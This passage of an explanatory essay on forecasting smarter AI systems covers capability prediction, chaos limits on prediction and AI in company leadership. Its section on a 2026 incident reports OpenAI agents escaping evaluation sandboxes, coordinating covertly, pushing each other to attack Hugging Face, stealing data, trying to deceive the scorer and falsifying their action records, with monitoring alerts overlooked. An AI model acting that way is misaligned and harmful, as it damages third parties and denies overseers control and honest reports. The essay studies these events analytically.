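Weaknesses can also disappear. If we count any score of 4 or below as weak, GPT-4 had eight weak abilities. Three of these (mathematics, reasoning about new problems, and hearing and speech) were no longer weak in GPT-5, while the score for storing memories stayed at zero. Someone in 2023 who expected all eight weaknesses to last would have been wrong about three within about two years, and the 2023 scores alone gave little indication of which three. Bundy was right that the weak areas would shrink,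 so a forecast based on a weakness should cover only a limited period, probably a short one.

### Forecasting success question by question

Ten scores are too few to show whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes a more detailed method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which describes each question by what answering it requires and uses this description to predict whether a model will succeed.

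Each question receives 18 ratings, each for how much it demands a different kind of thinking or knowledge. A rating of 0 means almost no demand, and the scale continues beyond 5. A puzzle about an obscure tax rule, for example, might need a lot of specialist knowledge but only simple arithmetic. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covered 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing tests. A program called an assessor uses these ratings, and another for how hard the answer is to guess, to predict whether the model will be right.

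The ratings have an advantage over ordinary test scores because they don't depend on how well current models perform. A question that requires a certain amount of reasoning still requires it after a new model has learned to answer it. The 2025 paper reports that the assessor has "high predictive power", including for tasks and tests that are new to it. If so, forecasters can use it to make better predictions than they could from a model's general reputation, which Bundy thought misled people.

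However, the assessor predicts only whether the model will succeed. If a question has one right answer, anyone who knows it can infer from a forecast of success what the model will write, but a forecast of failure doesn't identify the mistake the model will make. Failure leaves even more possibilities open for agents, because an agent that can't complete its task in the intended way may spend days trying something else. To predict what it will do, a forecaster needs to know its tendencies as well as its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* addresses how to measure these tendencies, which it calls propensities.

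### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that could not complete their tasks broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

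METR reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

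Knowing the models' weaknesses would have helped predict where the trouble would start. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Some were impossible because the flaw the agent was told to use could not give access to the flag. The agents rarely gave up, so a forecaster could have expected them to abandon the intended method on these tasks, but could not have predicted from the record of failures what they would do instead.

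The message board also helped agents get around the limits of their individual runs. When one agent met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, it passed on its notes. The newcomer then organised hundreds of others, assigning work directly or through other agents. Some projects continued after the agents that had started them stopped running. Messages also remained on the board when a technical reset would have wiped an agent's recent memory.

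The notes served as long-term memory for at least several days, longer than one might expect from Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about substitutes. An observer who assumed that no project could outlast a single agent's run would therefore have been wrong. Even with the notes, agents interfered with each other's work, and METR found no sign that they achieved their main aim, a general way to deceive the program that scored the test.

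In this test, the agents organised the coalition themselves, and OpenAI did not stop the test until after the attack. Bundy had expected people to organise coalitions of machines and to notice when a machine was attempting a task beyond its abilities.

### A mistake that made the agents harder to predict

The agents' attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent that just submitted its flag would have received full marks.

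This supports Yudkowsky's point that a system can be unpredictable without being more competent than the people watching it. OpenAI knew how it scored the test, and the agents were wrong about it. Someone who assumed that the agents shared OpenAI's knowledge would have expected them to submit their flags and stop. Predicting their actual behaviour would have required foreseeing both the mistake and how the agents would act on it. The copying argument does not apply to this mistake, just as it does not apply to KataGo's blunders.

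METR and OpenAI emphasise different motives for the attack. METR concludes that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they already knew how to get the flags and many were sure their tasks were impossible. OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a main cause of the incident, but agrees that many agents continued because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts are compatible if agents first looked for answers and later turned to the scorer. Even with the agents' written reasoning, it was not easy to establish why hundreds of them acted as they did.

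### What people had foreseen

Few of the general kinds of behaviour were new. AI developers have long known about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI gives the example of a boat-racing program from about ten years ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Language models had also proposed tampering with the files of a lost game of tic-tac-toe.

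OpenAI had prepared for some of this. Its technical report lists the risks that its network controls were meant to address, including unauthorised connections to the outside world and a lack of visibility into what the models were doing. In an interview three years earlier, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, had warned about several scenarios that had since come true, according to the technology newsletter Platformer.

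These forecasts described kinds of behaviour, but not how often or under what conditions each would occur. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Because the model's abilities were the same in both settings, someone who had watched it only in ChatGPT could have known its skills perfectly and still badly underestimated the danger in the test.

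### What came as a surprise

OpenAI had not expected the agents in the test to communicate, but it now believes that its own training led them to look for ways to collaborate. It had trained models to work together when given a tool for doing so, and the agents in the test had no such tool.

The agents also took on each other's aims. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group. One agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face seemed outside its instructions, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

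In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had been "very wrong about" when the investigation began. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately and trying to steal the answers. She had not expected the number of agents, the amount of messaging, their interest in the scorer, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another or their efforts to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, though the ones it found were small, obvious tests.

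Her list shows how hard it was to guess the particulars, even for an expert who knew what kind of event had happened. She formed these expectations after the attack, when OpenAI had published only a brief account, so they weren't forecasts in the usual sense. Earlier cases probably misled her too. Cotra says that a typical known case six months earlier involved one agent changing a test or finding a file of answers, and that she had expected something similar on a slightly larger scale.

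METR relied on error-prone AI agents for much of its analysis and warns that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. It thinks it has slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity on the message board, so the scale of the attack is more certain than the reasons for particular decisions.

Once the attack was under way, the group's behavior became easier to predict than its members' individual steps. More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted on the message board at that stage soon joined in. Anyone reading the board could have predicted that the next agent would join, and usually been right, without knowing what it would do after joining.

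### What OpenAI could have known beforehand

Many of the surprises were less surprising given OpenAI's own records. Agents had begun leaving notes for each other on 12 May and had gained internet access by 26 May, and an internal team noticed both around that time. In two training exercises that month, agents had also used other people's publicly exposed credentials to reach Hugging Face, although OpenAI has no evidence connecting the later one to the July attack.

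Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a further warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided not to stop the evaluation. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the importance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day.

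Someone who had all this information on 7 July could have made a fairly detailed forecast that agents with impossible tasks would try to cheat, look for a new way to communicate and try to get online, and that Hugging Face was one of the places they might go. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen, because it improved its monitors after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour.

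The exact route was much harder to foresee. The agents combined several previously unknown security flaws, some in the shared service and others in Hugging Face's systems. To name the steps in advance, a forecaster would have had to discover the same flaws, which takes the same skill as using them. The copying argument applies here as it does in chess, except that a defender who discovered a flaw in time could have repaired it, forcing the agents to find another way in.

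## Pinball and weather: systems no intelligence can predict for long

A skilled enough forecaster could have found the security flaws that the agents used to reach Hugging Face. Skill helps much less with a chaotic system, because small uncertainties grow exponentially and detailed prediction fails after a finite time. If no mind can predict such a system beyond that time, people may know at least one limit on a smarter agent without being as smart as it is.

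A chaotic system is deterministic rather than random, so a given state always leads to the same later history (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Chaos*, 2008). But two states that differ only slightly can have very different histories, and nobody can measure a state exactly.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with a simplified pinball machine. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The ball rolls without friction on a flat board, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

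Suppose that the player knows the ball's position only to within a small distance e, and compare two parallel paths that far apart:

1. The paths meet the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces in slightly different directions there, and the two directions differ by an angle of at least e/R.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles the difference. The paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2e/R.
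3. They spread apart on the way to the next disk and arrive at least 2Le/R apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R. Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, which gives a factor of 5. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it.

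If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size D, the number of bounces that anyone can foresee is at most

N = ln(D/e) / ln 5.

The number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Measuring k times more precisely adds ln k / ln 5 bounces, so a thousandfold improvement adds 6.9/1.6, or about 4.3.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
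|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.6 |
| 0.0000001 mm (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Heninger calls 12 bounces a limit in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. That limit is too low for an object as heavy as a pinball. The product of the two uncertainties must be at least ħ/2m, where m is the ball's mass and ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For an 80-gram ball rolling at one metre per second, the best compromise between them leaves a starting error of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would allow about 22 bounces. Heat makes the atoms in the ball and disks vibrate, which would probably make the path unpredictable sooner. Even without that vibration, a superintelligence would gain only ten bounces by measuring the ball's position to a ten-millionth of an atom's width.

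### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The same rule holds for other chaotic systems, with time in place of bounces. Physicists often measure this time in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. William Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 fairly simple chaotic systems. The best were large machine-learning models, which stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows by a factor of about 26 billion over that span, so forecasts can last this long only when the starting data are extremely precise, far more precise than measurements of the atmosphere.

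Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. The figure was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

If errors always took five days to double, forecasters could gain another five days each time they halved their initial error. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the phrase "butterfly effect", gave a reason in 1969 to expect smaller gains. Errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones, then spread to the large ones. Better measurement would confine the initial error to smaller features, where it grows faster. If the first improvement added five days to the forecast, the second two and a half, and each later one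 half as much as the one before, all possible improvements together would add no more than ten days.

Later estimates are slightly longer. One study that Vonich and Hakim cite found that cutting today's errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others, pairs of simulated atmospheres that started almost identical stopped resembling each other after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

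### An experiment with hindsight

Machine-learning weather models have made it easier to test the limit. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. It takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats this to forecast further ahead. It runs much faster than a traditional model, but it still starts from imperfect measurements. Like other models of its kind, it blurs small details at longer range, which can make its error scores look better than they should.

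Because GraphCast is a neural network, researchers can calculate how any change to the starting snapshots would alter the forecast. Vonich and Hakim used this to search for better starting points:

1. They ran a two-day forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere.
2. They compared it with what the weather then did.
3. They changed the starting snapshots slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.
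4. They lengthened the forecast by three days and continued in the same way.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjusted snapshots reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% every time. For 61 of the dates, they continued the search to 32 days with more precise arithmetic. These forecasts had about as much error after 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts after five. By a common standard, they remained useful for 27.5 days, and they retained slight skill until day 33.

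Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because finding the right starting snapshots required knowing how the weather turned out. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such snapshots in real time, so the two-week limit still holds for anyone forecasting next month's weather.

The experiment challenges a stronger claim, that no starting state consistent with the measurements could lead to an accurate forecast beyond two weeks. Vonich and Hakim found starting states that did, by making changes about as large as typical measurement errors. But this may prove little, because a search with hindsight might find a match by luck. According to *How chaotic is chaos?*, a blog post about accuracy claims in scientific machine learning, even a tiny region of starting states in a chaotic system contains "almost every" possible later history. However, the snapshots contained only about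 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to reproduce, so a close match was far from guaranteed.

A harder problem is that the adjusted snapshots may have made up for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a second model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21% at day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference.

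Vonich and Hakim (2026) examined this further in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, using 36 starting dates from 2017. This time they also tried adjusting the model instead of the snapshots.

| What they adjusted | Average error reduction over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting snapshots | 79% |
| The model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The model, separately for each day | 87% |

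Changing the model worked about as well as changing the snapshots, so the improvement doesn't show which of them was wrong. The last row also calls for caution, because a model with different settings for each day can learn the particular weather it has to match. Vonich and Hakim write that this result "raises uncertainty" about their earlier conclusion that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

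They then accepted a change to the snapshots only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts too. GraphCast's gain from the snapshots alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. So some of the corrections probably brought the starting state closer to the truth, though the two models may share errors.

Even if the 30-day result is right, it applies only to large weather patterns, because the version of GraphCast used divides the world into squares about 100 kilometres across. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI weather forecasting, therefore interprets the two-week limit as a limit on predicting the complete state of the atmosphere, and says parts of that state may stay predictable for longer. It adds that researchers have tested this only with GraphCast.

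The limit has held in practice, but it is too uncertain to serve as a firm bound on what a smarter forecaster could do. Some limit almost certainly remains. GraphCast is itself chaotic, and the difference between two of its forecasts that start from nearly identical states doubles about once a day.

### Whether chaos puts a low ceiling on skill

Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a superintelligence may have little advantage over people at a task for two opposite reasons. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well, like predicting a chaotic system far ahead. They define a superintelligence as having unlimited computing power and memory but bound by physical law, so any limit on its abilities also applies to every weaker mind.

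Some facts about a chaotic system often remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day three months from now, but historical records show how often it rains at that time of year. A superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed. In some systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to a kind of story people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI system in a sealed box says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories building the machines that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the story "ridiculous" because some event in the chain will depend on a chaotic system. It also notes that few people's worries about AI rest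 on a plan like this. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further, arguing from unpredictability that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones.

Critics reply that the argument proves too much, since people achieve a great deal in the same chaotic world. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that people have travelled to the Moon and survived in Antarctica. Chaos did not prevent these achievements, so it may not prevent much greater ones. Showing that it would requires arguing that people have already discovered nearly everything predictable about the world, which nobody has shown.

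Pinball supports this reply. Heninger admits that professional players get high scores by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it safely. In the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue. If so, being unable to predict 13 bounces between the disks does not limit a human player's score in practice, let alone a machine's.

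### Steering without long forecasts

Steering a chaotic system requires far less foresight than predicting it. Suppose that a machine could measure the pinball after every bounce and push it back to within 0.1 mm of the intended path. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, when the machine would correct it again, and this could continue for 100,000 bounces. To predict even 100 bounces without making corrections, the machine would need to know the ball's starting position to within about 10⁻⁷² m, a distance far smaller than an atom.

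Timing matters as well as precision. If the machine corrects the ball's path only every third bounce, the error reaches about 1.3 cm, which it may still be able to fix. If it waits until the fourth bounce, the error is over 6 cm and the ball has probably missed its disk. A commenter on the pinball discussion argues that speed, good prediction and strong interventions can substitute for one another. Fast but simple control systems already contain the chaotic plasma in experimental fusion reactors. A pendulum can balance upside down without any measurements if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

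An agent can also change the system. The same commenter lists ways to get a high score without playing better pinball, such as moving the ball with magnets, opening the back of the machine or forging a photograph of the display. An agent that does this, like a chess player who bribes the referee, is acting outside the closed domain to which the calculation applies.

Steering a chaotic system also has limits. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), corrections must arrive before the error grows large, and they must act on the same kind of disturbance that the system amplifies. Anyone trying to control the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust their efforts daily. A human brain may be much harder to control. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, as can the whole brain during an epileptic seizure, and errors in predicting such activity can grow within a second. Scientists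 disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic. If it is, an agent couldn't control a person by simulating their brain and choosing the perfect sentence. But people manipulate one another without simulations, by watching how the other reacts and trying again.

Other agents can also interfere. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post suggested that a small push can steer a chaotic system anywhere. Another replied that this works only while the pushing continues, and that a less intelligent opponent who reacts faster could keep cancelling the effects of the pushes.

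### What an observer can predict

An observer can therefore use the physics of a chaotic system to predict something about a smarter agent's method, without matching the agent's intelligence. If a competent agent's goal depends on such a system, the agent will not rely entirely on an exact long-range forecast of it. It will probably watch the system closely and correct its course often, prepare for a range of possible events, or avoid the chaotic parts. As with KataGo's rings, this prediction assumes that the agent understands its own limits.

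This doesn't mean that the agent's plans will be short. In an example from the pinball discussion, a government that wants to reduce hurricane damage can change its tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build on the coast. This plan works wherever individual storms strike. Chaos excludes only plans that depend on how the details turn out, and the observer still has to guess which of the remaining plans the agent will choose.

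The agent's exact actions become harder to predict when it keeps correcting its course, because it is responding to events that the observer can't foresee. An observer who has a complete copy of the pinball machine's control program, and so knows what it will do in every situation, still can't predict which way it will push the ball after the 30th bounce, because that depends on errors that are still too small to measure. Better steering makes the ball's path more certain, but each push remains as unpredictable as the disturbance it cancels.

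A thermostat does the same thing in a house. Anyone can predict that the living room will be at 20 degrees a month from now, but they would have to forecast the weather to say when the heating will switch on that day. The thermostat is not smarter than the people in the house, so its unpredictable actions, like those of a good poker player, are not evidence of superior intelligence.

An observer who watches the ball as it moves can predict the next push, and perhaps the one after that. The agent can predict further if it measures the ball more precisely, but its advantage grows only with the logarithm of the extra precision. Measuring a million times more precisely than the observer gives it fewer than nine extra bounces. That lead is small, but it could easily be enough to win a contest over the same ball.

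## Running a company: whether intelligence pays off in long-range strategy

A company's strategy may take ten years to pay off. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that a smarter agent's advantage shrinks over such long periods. They expect AI systems to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and some kinds of scientific work. But they doubt that these systems would be much better than people at leading companies or countries, where they think strategies too elaborate for humans to follow would bring little benefit. If they are right, an observer can rule out such strategies without being as smart as the agent.

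### Why the advantage should shrink

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Maximising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

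They argue that over a short period, a sophisticated forecaster beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin. Errors grow as the period lengthens, until the best forecast is no better than the rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill to apply. Weather forecasts behave this way, and Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts do too. They claim only that the many people involved in companies are hard to predict, not that companies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

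They also doubt that AI systems could easily learn long-range strategy. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. Suppose the only reward comes after H steps, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. A trial reaches the reward with probability 0.99^H, which is 37% for 100 steps but only 0.004% for 1,000. AlphaZero coped with this because chess allows few moves and a program can return to any position and try again. A company can't go back to last year and try a different strategy. Its owners could reward an AI system for intermediate results such as quarterly sales, but the system might then learn to raise quarterly sales at the expense of later years.

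### An AI adviser and an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use AI. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and may suggest decisions itself, but a person makes the choice. The adviser has to explain how each suggestion would improve something people can measure. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

An AI chief executive chooses the whole strategy, which may have no short explanation and may include steps that make no measurable progress. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because the player has an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so its owners would have to trust the system blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do this, since people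 already disagree about how well human chief executives perform.

An AI chief executive might instead have superhuman intuition. Barak and Edelman can't exclude this, but they saw no evidence for it in the AI systems of their time, when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, gives an example of human intuition. A fire officer ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed, and at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. He later worked out that the fire, which was burning in a basement he hadn't known about, had been too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire and had hardly responded to water.

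The officer could recognise the mismatch because he had seen many kitchen fires. Intuition of this kind needs practice on similar cases with quick, clear feedback, and few executives see more than a handful of ten-year strategies through. An AI system could study the records of thousands of companies, but those records don't show how each company would have done under a different strategy.

Barak and Edelman mainly compare a company that has a human leader, AI engineers and AI advisers with a company run entirely by AI. In a similar contest in chess, teams of a person and an engine regularly beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would now add nothing. This doesn't refute their argument, since they define winning at chess as a short-term goal, but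 it shows that access to the best tools keeps people competitive only while they still contribute to the decisions.

They also point out that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Quantum mechanics took humanity thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates can learn it. If an AI system can explain a brilliant strategy in a way that people can check, it can act as an adviser, and the company doesn't need an AI chief executive. This supports the case for human leaders, but it doesn't make the adviser's strategies easier to foresee, because a rival who never hears the explanation would still have to discover the strategy independently.

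### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman argue that long-range decisions depend less on intelligence, and cite as evidence tests that Swedish men took for military service, usually at 18. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 in the middle. Barak and Edelman discuss only the cognitive scores and earnings. The leadership scores come from the same army assessment, in which psychologists interviewed men whose cognitive score was at least 5.

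| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
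| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |

Doctors have the highest cognitive scores, about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man. The heads of large companies score about 0.85 above average and earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. They also doubt that companies are choosing badly, given how much they pay their leaders.

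Other research finds that chief executives are able but not exceptional. According to Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful*, the median head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* reports that such a chief executive often has more than a hundred subordinates who score higher on the qualities people associate with managers.

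### What the scores can show

A lower average score doesn't show that intelligence is less useful in a job, because the job may also select for other traits. Suppose performance in one job depends only on cognitive ability, while performance in another is the sum of cognitive ability and an independent leadership trait, both measured in standard deviations. Each job takes the best 5% of candidates.

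In the first job, the average cognitive score is 2.06. In the second, candidates' totals have a standard deviation of √2, so those selected have an average total of 2.06 × √2. Half of this comes from cognitive ability, which gives an average cognitive score of

2.06 / √2 ≈ 1.46.

An extra point of cognitive ability improves performance equally in both jobs, yet people in the second job have clearly lower scores. AI Impacts makes this objection without the calculation, suggesting that a trade-off between intelligence and a quality such as charisma could explain the Swedish figures.

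Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) found in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* that noncognitive ability was the trait that most distinguished Swedish chief executives from people in other highly skilled professions. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population for a combination of cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. In their 2014 working paper, Adams and colleagues could attribute less than a quarter of chief executives' extra pay to these traits.

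The trade-off explains the academics in the table better than the doctors. Economists score slightly above the heads of large companies on cognitive ability and well below them on leadership. Doctors score slightly below the company heads on leadership but are ahead by more on cognitive ability, so their total is higher. Something else must account for the difference. For example, medical schools select students by their academic results, and many able people may not want to run a company.

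Chief executives' average cognitive ability score rises with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7. Barak and Edelman count decisions that affect more people as having a longer horizon, so their argument implies that the heads of larger companies should need less cognitive ability. The scores aren't strong evidence against the argument, though, because large companies pay more and can choose from more candidates.

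It is also unclear which jobs have long horizons. One reader of the essay objected that many companies focus mainly on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election, while scientists may work towards a distant goal for years. The reader's example was the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it, but nobody could be sure the outline was useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

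Studies disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* instead reports that the relationship becomes steeper near the top. Differences in prestige between professions such as medicine, law and politics are also unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023). Pay is a poor measure of how far ahead someone plans.

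None of these studies can show how well a leader far beyond the human range would do. The army test gives its highest score to the top 4% of men, so it can't even distinguish the top 0.1% from those who barely reached that score.

### A small advantage over many decisions

Barak and Edelman claim that the best possible forecast takes less skill at long horizons, where a rule of thumb does as well as anything. AI Impacts thinks they have noticed a real effect but drawn too strong a conclusion, because finding good rules and knowing when to use them is itself difficult. For example, an investor who can't predict share prices can still reduce the risk of ruin by buying many different shares. This takes little skill once someone has explained it, but someone first had to work out that it reduces the risk.

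On this view, the benefit of each additional bit of intelligence falls at long horizons, but not necessarily to zero. AI Impacts therefore doubts that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. It adds that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

A small advantage matters more when a leader can use it often. Suppose that an AI chief executive makes the right decision 55% of the time and a human rival 50% of the time, and that all decisions are independent and equally important.

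| Decisions each leader makes | Chance that the AI gets more right than the human |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

After ten decisions, the AI still has about one chance in three of having made fewer good decisions than its rival, and some chance of a tie. With so few decisions, a better leader can easily look worse, which may partly explain why success at one company is a poor guide to success at the next. Barak and Edelman's example is Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT. A small advantage may hardly matter if a company's future depends on a few big strategic choices, but it becomes decisive if that future depends on thousands of choices about prices, staff and products.

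### Whether one surprising strategy is enough

Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI system needs only one strategy beyond human comprehension that works. To rule this out, Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails, which their general argument about unpredictability can't do.

The objection is right about what the argument proves, but an AI system must recognise a winning strategy before it can use it. A chess engine can do this by searching through the opponent's possible replies. In business, a thousand ten-year plans may look equally promising because nobody can tell in advance how customers and competitors will respond. If only one plan would work and the system can't tell which, it has a one in a thousand chance of picking it.

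A strategy can also surprise people without depending on a long forecast. An invention may transform an industry for decades, even though its makers can test it in a laboratory within weeks. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at this kind of work, and there is evidence that greater ability goes with more inventing even among the most able people. Sotala cites a study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people for decades. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held a patent, compared with about 1% of the general population. In a group selected as the top one in 10,000, 19% did.

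A company run by an AI could beat rivals run by humans without the complicated plans that Barak and Edelman consider useless. It could keep producing better products and decide what to do next after seeing how each one sold. An observer could predict this approach, but couldn't predict the products without inventing them.

### How far forecasting can improve

How quickly a smarter leader's advantage shrinks depends on how far ahead a better forecaster can predict. In 2016, Sotala drew on the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked volunteers to put probabilities on world events, such as Greece staying in the European Union until June 2012. The project's best participants, whom it called superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information, although the superforecasters had no special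 expertise on most of the questions.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives probability p to the answer that turns out to be right receives

2 × (1 − p)².

Zero is a perfect score, and always answering 50% gives 0.5. The last column of the table shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer every time to get each average score.

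| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Equivalent probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants, end of first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, end of first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, end of second year | 0.07 | 81% |

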